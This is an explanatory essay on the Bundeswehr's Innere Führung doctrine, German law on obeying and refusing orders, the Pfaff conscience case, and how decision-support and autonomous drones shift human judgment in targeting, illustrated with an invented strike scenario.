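# Innere Führung, the citizen in uniform and human judgment in automated warfare

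## What Innere Führung is and what is being automated

Innere Führung (literally "inner leadership") is the doctrine of leadership and soldierly conduct in the Bundeswehr, the armed forces that the Federal Republic of Germany founded in 1955. It ties military service to the values of the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949. Under it, soldiers keep the rights and political judgment of citizens while serving, obey within legal limits, and answer to their own conscience. The phrase has no settled English equivalent. *The principles of Innere Führung*, an older English page of the Bundestag, the German parliament, uses "leadership and civic education".

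German officials, officers, scholars and arms companies now appeal to Innere Führung when they argue about artificial intelligence in war. Software can search drone video for vehicles, recommend targets to a commander and steer a weapon onto them. The argument is that soldiers must be able to judge what they are doing and refuse a criminal order, so people have to keep control of such systems. People disagree about whether that follows and how much control would be enough. Some suspect that appealing to the doctrine does more to justify German military AI than to restrain it.

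### Why West Germany wanted soldiers who judge

The Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg) explains the doctrine through the two German armies that came before it. *Innere Führung* (2017), the BMVg's service regulation A-2600/1, describes the Reichswehr, the army of the Weimar Republic, as a state within the state that had kept the pre-democratic outlook of the Empire. The Wehrmacht, which followed under Hitler, increasingly became a willing tool of National Socialism. The regulation deals with the crimes briefly, saying that the armed forces were partly guilty of involvement in Nazism and partly misused by it. The record is worse than that wording suggests. Wehrmacht units helped to murder Jews in the occupied east, and about three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands. From 1934 soldiers had sworn unconditional obedience to Hitler by name, and after the war many cited that oath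 and their orders to explain why they had gone along.

West Germany had an advantage over Weimar because it built its army within a democracy that already had a constitution, whereas Weimar's founders took over an army with its own habits.

From 6 to 9 October 1950, fifteen former Wehrmacht officers met in secret at Himmerod, a Cistercian abbey in the Eifel hills, to advise Chancellor Konrad Adenauer on a German contribution to the defence of Western Europe. Ten of them had been generals or admirals, and some of those had little interest in reform. Wolf Graf von Baudissin (1907–1993), a general staff major, was one of the two lowest-ranking men there. He clashed with Hermann Foertsch, a former general of infantry who sat on the same committee. *Die Konzeption der „Inneren Führung“ der Bundeswehr* (2017), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research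 service, quotes the historian Detlef Bald as saying that the finished draft of the memorandum contained not a single sentence on reforming the military. Baudissin threatened not to sign it, and the others let him add some. Under his additions, the Germans would have to create something fundamentally new without relying on the forms of the old Wehrmacht, their contingent must not become a state within the state, and soldiers, individually and as a body, were to affirm democracy out of inner conviction. In Bald's reading, the rest of the text still treated the Wehrmacht as the standard for everything.

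Baudissin also wrote the memorandum's fifth section, on the "inner structure" of the new forces. Its first sentence treats a soldier's character and education as equal in importance to training. The retired colonel Reinhold Janke quotes it in *70 Jahre Bundeswehr* (2025), an anniversary issue of the Zeitschrift für Innere Führung, the Bundeswehr's magazine on the doctrine. Baudissin saw himself as resuming the reforms that Gerhard von Scharnhorst had begun in Prussia after the defeat of 1806 and that had stalled by 1819.

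In the same issue the military historian Thorsten Loch argues that the planning began before Himmerod. Former general staff officers had been at work since 1947, in a network that the United States built up in its occupation zone. In January 1950 three former generals produced an eight-page "discussion plan", and a fuller memorandum went to Adenauer that summer. Loch finds three lasting ideas in these papers: equal membership of the West, a joint structure for army, navy and air force, and the embedding of the military in state and society. He credits the third to Foertsch, whose recommendations Baudissin fought at Himmerod. This makes Bald's contrast between reformer and reactionary look too simple. Loch also traces some of what was later considered modern leadership, such as teamwork and the rejection of pointless barrack-square drill, to the Wehrmacht's wartime experience.

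He still credits Baudissin and his staff with the central idea. They expected a future war to be fought with political ideas and propaganda as well as weapons. They thought a soldier in such a war had to know what he was fighting for, and could credibly defend the freedom of a constitutional state only if he had experienced that freedom in service. So the disagreement is mostly about where rearmament began. Both accounts attribute the idea of the thinking soldier to Baudissin. In Loch's account, the idea had a military purpose from the start, because a soldier who believed in his cause would fight better.

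The reformers had trouble naming their doctrine. "Inner structure" was a Wehrmacht term, and their opponents did not understand "citizen in uniform". They settled on "Innere Führung", which the government office that later became the defence ministry adopted on 5 March 1953. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, and the Bundeswehr celebrates 12 November of that year as its birthday. Some in the forces mocked the new doctrine as the "soft wave".

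The first handbook, published in 1957, introduced the idea of conscience. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages point out that the Bundeswehr went beyond the Himmerod text here. It now held that a person who swears an oath does not surrender himself totally to whoever receives it. Disobedience became legitimate where an order served no official purpose, violated human dignity or would lead to a crime. The handbook's writers wanted to honour the officers who had tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 as examples for the new army, when many West Germans still disagreed with honouring them.

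Binding rules on Innere Führung came later. According to a Bundeswehr history of the doctrine, the government declared in its 1970 defence White Paper that anyone who rejected the principles of Innere Führung was unfit to be a superior. The first service regulation on the subject followed in 1972.

### What the regulation contains

A-2600/1 descends from that 1972 text. The ministry rewrote it several times, and Janke, who worked on the 2008 version, thinks each rewriting also reflected the spirit of its day. The BMVg's brochure *Innere Führung* quotes a passage from the old regulation, ZDv 10/1, that remains unchanged in A-2600/1: through Innere Führung the Bundeswehr realises the values and norms of the Basic Law, and its guiding ideal is the citizen in uniform.

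Version 2 took effect on 6 November 2017, and the ministry set 5 November 2022 as the deadline for reviewing it. At least one annex, the 1982 guidelines on military tradition, was already marked "under revision" in 2017, and a new decree on tradition followed in 2018. The ministry declares the core of the doctrine unchangeable and says everything else needs constant development, so any dispute about new weapons can become a dispute about what belongs to the core.

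The BMVg names four aims:

- *Legitimation*: to give soldiers ethical, legal, political and social reasons for what they do, and to make the sense of a mission understandable to them.
- *Integration*: to keep the Bundeswehr part of state and society, to win citizens' understanding for its task, and to involve soldiers in changes within the forces.
- *Motivation*: to strengthen soldiers' readiness to do their duty, to take responsibility and to obey in a way that their conscience guides, and to preserve discipline and cohesion.
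- *Internal order*: to align the inner life of the forces with the law while keeping them effective.

The third aim includes both discipline and conscience, and the tension between them runs through the whole doctrine. The ministry evidently expects them to support each other. It makes the same assumption more broadly when it promises both the highest possible military performance and the highest possible degree of freedom and rights for soldiers.

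The citizen in uniform is the doctrine's ideal of a soldier who keeps a citizen's rights, political judgment and moral responsibility while serving. The ministry requires such a soldier to be a free personality, act as a responsible citizen and stay ready for the mission. Two ideas about rights lie behind the ideal. The first is that soldiers have fundamental rights, in principle to the same extent as everyone else, although statutes restrict some of them for military reasons. The second is that soldiers must respect the fundamental rights of others, everywhere and at all times. The ministry derives the title "citizen in uniform" from the second idea, and adds in the same paragraph that service can in the last resort mean killing and that soldiers on operations make decisions of conscience. Human dignity both justifies military service and limits it. For a debate about targeting, the duty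 towards others matters more than the soldier's own rights, because anyone hit by a strike has dignity too.

The ministry says Innere Führung applies in every situation, from barracks life to combat in mortal danger. It lists the ability to make moral judgments among the qualities of a soldier, alongside courage and discipline. It wants people to act "from insight" (translated), which means they should understand the reason for what they are told to do. For the same reason, the principles of Innere Führung include mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and leaves the subordinate free to choose the means, and legal limits on command and obedience.

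The phrase "principles of Innere Führung" appears in the law on the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, but the legislature never defined it. The ministry therefore set eight criteria of its own, including integration into society, the citizen in uniform and soldiers' rights of participation. Soldiers must follow the regulation, but a good part of its content comes from the ministry, which also buys the weapons. Anyone who claims that Innere Führung forbids a certain machine has to argue from general terms such as dignity, responsibility and conscience.

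### Teaching and oversight

The Bundeswehr's centre of expertise for the doctrine, the Zentrum Innere Führung, is in Koblenz. It develops the doctrine and trains leaders in it. It has a staff of 220 soldiers and civilians, according to its factsheet (Zentrum Innere Führung, 2024). Part of the oversight comes from outside the ministry, from the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, whom the Bundestag elects for five years. The commissioner can visit any unit unannounced and demand files from the ministry, which may refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy. Any soldier may write to the commissioner directly, without going through superiors, and nobody may punish a soldier for it. The present commissioner, Henning Otte, took office in 2025, and the office handled more than 4,000 cases that year. In his annual report to parliament, *Jahresbericht 2025* (Wehrbeauftragter des Deutschen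 Bundestages, 2026), he finds that most superiors seek dialogue and look after their people, but that the practice of Innere Führung depends considerably on the personality and attitude of the individual superior. A doctrine that relies this much on character will be applied unevenly in any army, whether or not it uses automated systems. One of the cases in the report is a reserve officer who made a soldier lie in a puddle for an hour and a half at seven degrees Celsius.

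In 2023 the Bundeswehr added a handbook, the *Handbuch Innere Führung*, to which about 40 people contributed, most of them serving. In the foreword, the Centre's staff predict that artificial intelligence combined with robotics will revolutionise warfare. They add that human responsibility for the use of new kinds of weapons must remain "indivisible" (translated). The foreword states a principle but does not list the tasks that a machine may take over. Identifying those tasks requires looking at what people do in a headquarters and at a weapon.

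### Four kinds of automation

Much of the argument about "AI in the military" goes wrong because the phrase covers both typing aids and machines that kill. This section distinguishes four kinds of military AI.

*Staff work* is the paperwork of a headquarters. A program that condenses forty radio reports into one page or drafts a convoy timetable automates this work without proposing targets or firing weapons.

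A *decision support* system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. For example, software might compare video from several drones, mark a vehicle as a probable rocket launcher and put it at the top of a list.

A *weapon that attacks after human approval* finds or follows a target by itself but needs a person's permission to attack. A loitering munition, for example, is an explosive drone that circles over an area until someone directs it at a target or it finds one. In this mode, it sends its operator a picture and dives only if the operator approves.

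An *autonomous weapon system* needs no such permission. Once people have activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used a defensive version for decades, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles once the crew switches it to automatic. The same loitering munition becomes an autonomous weapon if its crew lets it strike whatever matches a stored description.

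### One strike in four versions

An invented case shows what each kind leaves to people. A German battalion is defending a bridge used by supply trucks and refugees. Enemy rockets keep hitting the road, and the commander, Lieutenant Colonel Meinert, has orders to stop them. One launcher has parked beside a barn. Washing hangs in the farmyard because the family has not left. In all four versions of the case, the battalion's weapon is the same small explosive drone.

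In the first version the battalion has automated only its staff work. Software condenses the night's reports and drafts the written order. Sergeant Yilmaz watches the video from a reconnaissance drone herself, finds the launcher, notices the washing and reports both. Meinert decides to wait until the launcher pulls out onto the road, and a pilot then flies the explosive drone into it by remote control. People make every decision about the strike, but they rely on a summary written by software. Suppose a village policeman had radioed at midnight that the family was refusing to leave, and the software had left this out as unimportant. If Yilmaz had also missed the washing, Meinert would still have decided freely, but without knowing that the family might still be there.

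With decision support, Yilmaz no longer searches the video herself. The system has gone through the video from six drones and shows her a still of the launcher with a probability of 91 per cent, an estimate that nobody is nearby, and a recommendation to strike at once. She can still open the full video and look around the yard, and Meinert can still say no or wait. But both now start from the system's answer instead of an open question, and have to find a reason to depart from it.

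In the third version, Meinert sends the drone up early and tells it what to look for and where. It finds the launcher and sends a picture to its operator, a corporal named Behrens, who can approve or reject the attack. Behrens has perhaps twenty seconds before the launcher moves. The picture is centred on the vehicle, and the washing may be at the edge of the frame or outside it. The drone dives only if Behrens approves, so a person judges this attack on this vehicle. How good that judgment is depends on the picture, the time, and what Behrens knows about the farm.

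In the fourth version, enemy jamming has made the radio link useless. Meinert draws a box of four by six kilometres on the map, limits the flight to two hours, enters the launcher's type as the only permitted target and has the drone launched. It finds the vehicle by the barn and dives without anyone having seen the washing. Meinert made serious decisions before the launch, when he could have asked whether people still lived in the box, drawn it smaller or kept the drone on the ground. But those decisions were about the area as a whole, and he made none about that farm.

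| Decision | Staff work | Decision support | Attack after approval | Attack by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to hunt launchers here at all | Meinert | Meinert | Meinert | Meinert |
| Whether this vehicle is a launcher | Yilmaz | Software proposes, Yilmaz checks | Drone proposes, Behrens checks | Drone |
| Whether the risk to people nearby is acceptable | Meinert, for this farm | Meinert, for this farm, with the software's estimate | Meinert for the area, Behrens for this farm | Meinert, for the area only |
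| Whether to strike now | Meinert | Meinert, on a recommendation | Behrens | Drone |
| Whether to break off at the last moment | Pilot | Pilot | Behrens, while the link holds | Nobody |

The top row is the same in every column, so defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly say that a human always starts the attack. Their critics look at the rows below. The largest change there is between the third and fourth versions, because in the fourth no human makes a judgment about this particular farm. Smaller losses of human judgment come earlier and are easier to overlook, because the same people hold the same formal powers in the second version as in the first.

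The four kinds describe how machines are used, and a single battle can include all four. Meinert's staff might read a machine-written summary, take a target area from a recommendation and send out a drone that requires approval. The drones in the third and fourth versions can be the same aircraft with different settings, and a crew might well change the setting when the jamming starts and Behrens's screen goes dark.

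## When a German soldier must obey and when not

Corporal Behrens would normally change the drone's setting only on an order from Lieutenant Colonel Meinert, and he would have to know whether he must obey it. A few short provisions in three statutes answer that question. Sections 10 and 11 of the Soldiers Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten*, 1956) set out the duties of superiors and subordinates to each other. The Military Penal Code (*Wehrstrafgesetz*, 1957) defines an order in section 2 and deals with criminal orders and disobedience in sections 5 and 22. Section 3 of the Code of Crimes against International Law (*Völkerstrafgesetzbuch*, 2002) covers soldiers who commit war crimes on orders.

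The Bundestag defence committee, which worked on the draft of the Soldiers Act, was convinced that there could be no blind obedience in a modern force. It expected the new conditions of military life to require soldiers to decide much more for themselves than before. The committee still wanted soldiers to obey, and the act makes refusal the exception.

### What counts as an order

Section 2 of the Military Penal Code defines an order as a military superior's instruction to a subordinate to behave in a certain way, given with a claim to obedience. The superior may give it in writing, orally or in some other way, for a single case or in general. A superior is anyone with the authority to give a soldier orders. A government regulation determines who has that authority, based on post, rank, special arrangement or the person's own declaration. Officers can declare themselves superiors only to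 help in an emergency, to keep discipline or security, or to create a single command in a critical situation.

Because an order can take any form, a sentence in a ministry document can be one. The key at the front of the BMVg's 2026 AI concept, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, includes a symbol for passages that are orders under section 2. Such a passage must come from people with authority over soldiers, however it reaches its readers.

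Under section 10 of the Soldiers Act, superiors may give orders only for official purposes and only within international law, statutes and service regulations, and they are responsible for the orders they give. Section 11 requires subordinates to carry out orders to the best of their ability, completely, conscientiously and without delay. An order can be unlawful under section 10 and still bind the subordinate under section 11.

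### Orders that bind, orders a soldier may refuse, orders a soldier must refuse

Most orders are binding, including some unlawful ones. If Meinert tells the pilot to fly the explosive drone into the rocket launcher once the launcher is alone on the road, the pilot has to do it. If a company commander orders a parade in a uniform that the dress regulations do not allow, the soldiers still have to wear it. In *Strenger Verweis wegen Einfahrens in einen für den Verkehr gesperrten Bereich* (2022), the military bench of the Federal Administrative Court, the 2. Wehrdienstsenat, held that a soldier who carries out an unlawful but binding order is not to blame for the breaches of duty involved.

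A soldier may refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. Bundeswehr slides for trainee air force sergeants give the examples of humiliation and cleaning the boss's private car. These grounds are not exhaustive, since section 22 of the Military Penal Code introduces its examples with "in particular". The 2. Wehrdienstsenat also treats some dangerous orders as non-binding. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court accepted for the first time that freedom of conscience can release a soldier from an order, as Hebeler notes in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*. A soldier may still choose to obey a non-binding order. A private who washes the car commits no offence, although the superior who ordered her to do it may have.

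A soldier must refuse an order if obeying it would be a crime. If Meinert told the pilot to steer the drone into the family in the farmyard, the pilot would have to refuse. A recruit may refuse a sergeant's order to crawl through the barracks barking like a dog, but a corporal ordered to make his recruits do it must refuse, because degrading treatment of a subordinate is a crime under the Military Penal Code. The air force slides blur this difference by listing criminal orders among those a soldier need not obey, although section 11 of the Soldiers Act forbids obeying them.

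### When the soldier is mistaken

Soldiers have to sort an order into one of these classes themselves, often quickly, and they can get it wrong in either direction.

| What the soldier does | What the soldier wrongly believes | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a criminal order | That obeying is no crime | No guilt, unless the crime was obvious from the circumstances known to the soldier |
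| Refuses a binding order | That obeying would be a crime | No punishment if the soldier could not have avoided the mistake |
| Refuses a binding order | That it does not bind for some other reason, such as human dignity | No punishment if the soldier could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have used legal remedies instead; if remedies were a reasonable option, a court may still waive punishment |
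| Refuses a non-binding order | That it binds | No crime of disobedience |

These rules are more lenient toward mistaken obedience than mistaken refusal. A soldier who obeys a criminal order in good faith is guilty only if the crime was obvious, and has no general duty to investigate. A soldier who refuses a lawful order in good faith must show that the error was unavoidable. Open refusal carries up to three years in prison. Failing to follow an order carries the same maximum if it at least negligently causes a serious consequence, such as danger to someone's life, and up to five years in especially serious cases. A soldier who is merely in doubt therefore has good reason to obey. In its regulation on Innere Führung, the BMVg presents the legal limits on command as a protection for soldiers and adds that nobody may suffer a disadvantage for using their rights. That description is fair for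 soldiers who refuse correctly but less reassuring for those who are unsure.

The courts partly decide how obvious a crime must be. In BGH (2009), Germany's highest criminal court dealt with instructors who had staged mock hostage-takings in which they treated their subordinates degradingly. It also considered when subordinates who take part can rely on a superior's order. Under section 3 of the *Völkerstrafgesetzbuch*, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders has a similar excuse, but it does not cover genocide or crimes against humanity. Section 3 also omits the reference to circumstances known to the soldier, though it is hard to see how a crime could be obvious to someone who did not know the facts.

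### A machine's recommendation is not an order

Sergeant Yilmaz has no duty to obey the system's recommendation unless a person with authority has ordered that it be followed. The recommendation looks much like an instruction because it is specific and urgent and appears on the same screen as messages from the brigade. But a program is not a military superior, since it holds no post or rank and cannot take command by declaration.

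Section 11 of the Soldiers Act also allows certain people to give soldiers official instructions that are not orders. The rules of the federal civil service apply to these instructions, and they require the recipient to raise doubts about legality with superiors. This category does not fit the software either, because it too presupposes an authorised person. A defence lawyer might invoke the Code of Crimes against International Law, whose excuse extends to directives that are in practice as binding as an order. An operator who has learned that nobody in the headquarters ever overrules the system could say that its recommendations were binding in practice. The argument has some force as a description of the headquarters but looks weak in law, since a directive needs someone who directs, and a court would probably look for the superior who created the pressure.

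The recommendation therefore leaves the operator freer than an order would, but also less protected. Yilmaz is not disobeying if she ignores it. If she follows it and something terrible happens, she cannot plead superior orders. The ordinary rules on mistakes still apply, so she is not guilty of murder if she honestly mistakes a tractor for a launcher.

Soldiers may not always be able to tell a recommendation from an order. One soldier drove into a part of a training ground that was closed to traffic because a person who was not his superior had told him to. The Truppendienstgericht Süd, in *Einfahren in einen für den Verkehr gesperrten Bereich eines Truppenübungsplatzes* (2021), held him blameless because he had taken the instruction for a binding order and, given the situation and his personality, could not have avoided the mistake. On appeal, the 2. Wehrdienstsenat set the judgment aside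 and gave him a severe reprimand. It still accepted that a mistake about whether there is an order can excuse a soldier, by analogy with a rule of criminal law that requires the mistake to be unavoidable.

The same confusion could arise at a screen. Meinert can give an order by clicking on a recommendation and sending it to the pilot. If the pilot's display uses the same red box for targets Meinert has ordered him to strike and targets the software has only recommended, he may attack without an order, believing he has one. A court would then have to decide whether he should have known that he had no order.

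### The software recommends and the operator decides

In the simplest case, the software proposes the launcher by the barn as a target and Meinert decides. His decision becomes an order when he passes it to the pilot, and from then on the law applies as it would have in 1956. Yilmaz can notice a problem while she checks the video, and Meinert can notice one before he gives the order. The pilot, who steers the drone and sees what it is flying into, can notice one until the last seconds of the flight.

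The recommendation still affects what each of them can be blamed for. The software's estimate that nobody is nearby is one of the circumstances known to the pilot. If people are hidden behind the barn, it is less obvious to a pilot who has read the estimate that the strike is illegal than to one who has not. A wrong reassurance can excuse people who rely on it in good faith. The law has always treated wrong reports from human scouts the same way, although soldiers can ask a scout how he knows what he reports.

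Meinert may also be more careful than the law requires. A launcher that is shelling a supply road is a lawful target, even with a farmhouse nearby. Under German law, an attack is a war crime if the attacker expects as certain that it will harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. Washing on a line is not enough to establish that such harm is certain. Meinert may still wait for the launcher to pull out onto the road because he thinks that is better, and he does not have to give anyone a legal argument for waiting.

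### A superior orders soldiers to follow the recommendations

Suppose Meinert loses patience with delays and orders his operators to approve an attack on every vehicle that the system rates above 90 per cent. His instruction is an order, since a superior may give orders in general as well as for a single case. The software's output is still not an order, but Behrens knows from each new rating above 90 per cent that Meinert's order applies.

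Meinert can examine the legality of this order when he writes it, asking how often the system mistakes a grain lorry for a launcher and whether people are still in the area. He must stay within international law, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so he may not forbid Behrens to look at the picture. Meinert cannot look at the farm himself at that point because the system has not found it yet, whereas Behrens will see it for about twenty seconds.

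Section 11 still forbids Behrens to follow an order if doing so would be a crime, and whether it would be depends on what he would be doing when he presses the button. He might therefore have to obey a general order for the launcher on the open road but refuse it for the launcher with children playing around it.

But Behrens has lost the freedom that Meinert had in the previous case. There the software only recommended, so Meinert could reject its proposal without having to justify himself under the law of obedience. If Behrens rejects the proposal, he disobeys his commander and needs a ground that the law recognises. He sees washing, suspects that a family is at home and would prefer to wait. If he waits, and the launcher fires on the road and kills a truck driver, a prosecutor could ask whether he disobeyed an order with serious consequences. He would have to argue that the order was not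 binding, or that his mistake in thinking so was unavoidable. Much of the good that human judgment does in targeting comes from holding back strikes that would not have been crimes. An order of this kind removes most of that good, even though the duty to refuse criminal orders formally remains.

Behrens could read Meinert's order more generously. In the foreword to its handbook, the Bundeswehr expects soldiers to depart from their task when an order obviously no longer fits the situation. Behrens could then report the washing and hold fire, since Meinert presumably never wanted launchers struck whatever the consequences. This reading is sensible, and many commanders would back him, but it helps him less if the commander wrote "every vehicle" and meant it.

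Apart from open rebellion, refusal becomes a crime when a soldier persists after the superior has repeated the order. This gives the soldier a chance to object once, hear the order again and think about it, but twenty seconds is too short for that exchange.

### A superior orders the release of an autonomous weapon

In the last case, the radio link is jammed and Meinert orders Behrens to let the drone find and attack targets on its own inside the area marked on the map. Behrens only has to switch the setting and launch. Whether that would be a crime depends on an attack that has not happened yet, at a place nobody has chosen.

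Meinert can recognise illegality while he plans the mission, and Behrens can recognise it until he launches the drone. After launch, neither can unless the drone reports back, and even then they can stop it only if they have kept a way to recall it. The drone itself only detects shapes. It has no duty under section 11 and cannot refuse an order in that section's sense, even if its makers programmed it to break off when it detects people.

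This case is the basis for the claim that automation moves the last moment of refusal from the attack to the activation. The claim is right about an autonomous weapon that cannot be recalled, but not about automation in general. With decision support, the pilot can still refuse in the final seconds, and with a drone that requires approval, Behrens can still refuse at the moment of attack, however badly placed he is to do so. The claim is also right about mines, a much older weapon, because a soldier who lays one has no later chance to refuse what it does. A gunner who fires at a map reference loses control as well, but he is aiming at a particular place and the shell lands within a minute or so, whereas the autonomous drone searches 24 square kilometres for two hours.

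The change in timing also changes what Behrens can know, and that weakens the duty to refuse more than the timing itself does. He must refuse if a crime would be committed, but he is guilty of obeying only if he realises this or if it is obvious from the circumstances known to him. At the barn he could have seen the place for himself, while at the launch site he has only a map, a target description and whatever Meinert has told him about the area, so less can be obvious to him. The duty is worded as before but will seldom apply, and if the drone kills the family, he will usually, and quite fairly, be excused.

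### Judging the mission by its limits

Defenders of such weapons can reply that Behrens can still judge the limits of the mission by looking at the area, the duration, the permitted targets and the number of civilians likely to be there. He may even judge better than he would have at the screen, because he now has time to take ten minutes over it, ask Meinert a question and talk to Yilmaz.

The reply works well for some missions. If Meinert orders the drone to attack warships in an empty stretch of sea for half an hour, Behrens knows beforehand nearly everything about each possible attack that he would know at the moment of impact, so he can obey. If Meinert permits attacks on "any truck" along the road that the refugees use, Behrens must refuse to launch the drone, because he knows that it will hit a family, even if he does not know which one.

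Meinert's actual order lies between these. Its target is a specific military vehicle, which counts in its favour, but the box contains farms, some perhaps still inhabited. From the limits alone, Behrens can tell that the drone may strike a launcher close to people. He cannot tell whether it will, or whether the harm would be disproportionate if it did. He is therefore in doubt, and under the rules on mistakes a soldier in doubt is well advised to obey. He can judge the activation order to the extent that its limits let him foresee the worst attack the drone may carry out. Drawing the box around a single wood, or ending the mission after ten minutes, would help him judge the order more than a general lecture on his right to refuse would.

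He also has to trust that the drone will keep to the limits. The description of a launcher helps only if the software can tell a launcher from a long farm trailer under a tarpaulin, and Behrens cannot test that beside the launch rail. A gunner relies on engineers' firing tables without recalculating them, but the spread of shells from a gun is fairly regular, while recognition errors depend on the scene in ways that even the engineers may not predict. Behrens can judge the order only if someone has tested the drone on scenes like this one and told him plainly how it fails.

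He also needs the local facts. Suppose the policeman's midnight call did reach Meinert, who knows that a family is refusing to leave a farm inside the box, but the order Behrens receives gives only the coordinates, the two hours and the target type. The limits look reasonable to Behrens, so he launches, and the law excuses him because he did not know about the family. Meinert's responsibility as commander is a separate matter. If Meinert had added a line about the farm to the order, Behrens could have asked him to exclude the farm from the box.

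## Freedom of conscience and the refusal of an order

Suppose Lieutenant Colonel Meinert had told Corporal Behrens about the farm, Behrens had asked him to leave it out of the box, and Meinert had declined because launchers are often hidden there. The order may still be lawful, but Behrens might find that he cannot in good conscience launch the drone. He would then have to rely on article 4 of the Basic Law. Paragraph 1 makes freedom of conscience inviolable, and under paragraph 3 the state may not compel anyone against their conscience to do military service involving the use of arms.

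### What counts as a decision of conscience

German courts use a formula that the Federal Constitutional Court coined in 1960. Under it, a decision of conscience is a serious moral decision, guided by the categories of good and evil, which a person in a particular situation experiences as unconditionally binding, so that he could not act against it without serious distress. Hebeler points out that this is hardly a definition. The courts leave the subject matter open because nobody can know in advance which order will trouble whose conscience, but they limit the right by requiring that the conflict reach the core of the person's character.

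Imagine four officers ordered to work on a program that may help in a foreign war. The first thinks the order is unlawful because the war breaks the UN Charter. She has a legal doubt, and a good lawyer might persuade her otherwise. The second disagrees politically: he thinks the war is foolish and voted against the government that supports it. The third is uneasy and sleeps badly, but would carry on if her colonel insisted. Only the fourth has made a decision of conscience. He believes that by helping he would share in killing people who ought not to die, and he could not do it even if refusing ended his career.

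In Hebeler's account, legal doubt can set off a conflict of conscience but never amounts to one by itself. Even a far-fetched legal opinion can lead to a genuine conflict; a sensible doubt only makes the conflict easier to believe. A soldier can also have a strong legal objection without appealing to her conscience. The Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties association, describes such a case in *Völkerrechtswidriges bei der Bundeswehr*. Christiane Ernst-Zettl, a medical sergeant in Afghanistan in 2005, refused her commander's order to take off her Red Cross armband and go on patrol with a machine gun. She objected that this would break the Geneva Conventions, and the Bundeswehr opened disciplinary proceedings against her.

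### Leaving armed service or refusing one order

Paragraph 3 is for people who reject armed service altogether. The conscription law of 1956 limited it to those who oppose every use of weapons between states, and the Constitutional Court accepted that reading in 1960. Someone who objects to a single war, or only to weapons that select their own targets, does not qualify. Objectors apply to a federal office. Under its instructions, published by the freedom-of-information platform FragDenStaat, having volunteered as a career soldier is a reason to doubt the claim. In an old case that the legal magazine LTO retells in *Kriegsdienst*, the Federal Court of Justice held that a conscript had to keep obeying orders until the authorities recognised him as an objector.

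Courts have both widened and questioned this right. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2012) abandoned a line of decisions dating from 1985 and let serving medical soldiers seek recognition as conscientious objectors too. In January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice held that Germany may extradite an objector to Ukraine even though he would have to fight there, and it did not rule out suspending the right in Germany in an extreme emergency. The Humanistische Union's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* argues, by contrast, that war is the core case of the right and that the state may weigh the right against staffing needs only in peacetime.

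Paragraph 1 can help a soldier who accepts armed service and stays in uniform but cannot carry out one particular order. Behrens is in that position, because he does not object to destroying rocket launchers. The soldier whom the Federal Administrative Court released from an order in 2005 was in the same position.

### Major Pfaff's refusal

Florian Pfaff joined the Bundeswehr in 1976 and became a career officer. In early 2003 he was a major in the armed forces office, working on SASPF, a project to move the Bundeswehr's logistics, personnel and accounts onto standard business software. The project was much closer to automating staff work than to building a weapon, although Nikolaus Schultz, in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, calls it software for a weapons system.

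The United States and Britain attacked Iraq on 20 March 2003. Germany sent no troops to the invasion but helped in other ways. Deutsche Welle's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* reports Pfaff's point that German soldiers were guarding American bases in Germany, which freed American troops for Iraq. He also pointed out that German soldiers were flying on NATO reconnaissance missions over Turkey. American aircraft operating in Iraq could also cross German airspace. Pfaff thought the war was illegal and feared that his software would support it.

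Pfaff withdrew his cooperation on the day the war began, according to the Humanistische Union's *HU macht Radio*, a sympathetic account. Wolf-Dieter Narr (2006) adds in *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden* that Pfaff refused orders twice in April. He had talked to a military chaplain, the unit doctor, the parliamentary commissioner and his disciplinary superior. The superior could not rule out that the program would support German participation in the war, and did not want to discuss whether the war was legal. Doctors at a Bundeswehr hospital examined Pfaff's mental health for a week and found nothing wrong. According to the Humanistische Union, his superiors then ordered him to stop examining whether he was taking part in a crime.

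A military court demoted Pfaff to captain in February 2004. He appealed, and so did the Bundeswehr's disciplinary attorney, who wanted him dismissed from the forces. On 21 June 2005 the 2. Wehrdienstsenat of the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in a 126-page judgment (2 WD 12.04).

### How the court reasoned

The judges began with the word "conscientiously" in section 11 of the Soldiers Act. They took it to mean that the act calls for soldiers who think about what they are doing. Conscience was therefore already part of the legal duty to obey. They also held that a soldier keeps the protection of article 4(1) in military matters even if he has never applied to leave armed service under article 4(3).

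They then examined whether Pfaff had really made a decision of conscience. According to Schultz, this requires facts showing that the decision was serious, deep and absolutely binding for the person, but the court does not judge whether it was right. There was plenty of such evidence in Pfaff's case. He had sought out many conversations to find out whether he was "completely off track" (translated), and he had stayed open to other people's arguments. He had also concluded that international law sets an ethical minimum, so that helping with the war would be evil as well as illegal.

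The judges wrote almost thirty pages on the war itself and found "grave concerns" about its legality. Schultz considers these remarks incidental to the decision. Ilja Baudisch (2006), in *Germany v. N*, gives them more weight and summarises the ruling as protecting a soldier who reasonably believed the war illegal. If Baudisch is right, a soldier needs a respectable legal argument to support his conscience. Otherwise he only needs to be sincere, which should be enough under the formula the court adopted.

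Finally, the court weighed Pfaff's conscience against the defence minister's power of command under article 65a of the Basic Law. It looked for a solution that would damage neither more than necessary, and derived duties for both sides. A soldier must report the conflict as soon as possible, avoid doing so at a bad moment, and press for a solution. The superiors must take the conflict seriously, give the soldier the relevant facts as fully as they can, and offer other work that spares his conscience. Pfaff's superiors had thought they were not competent to explain the legal questions about Iraq, but the court showed that this was part of their job.

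### Critics and later rulings

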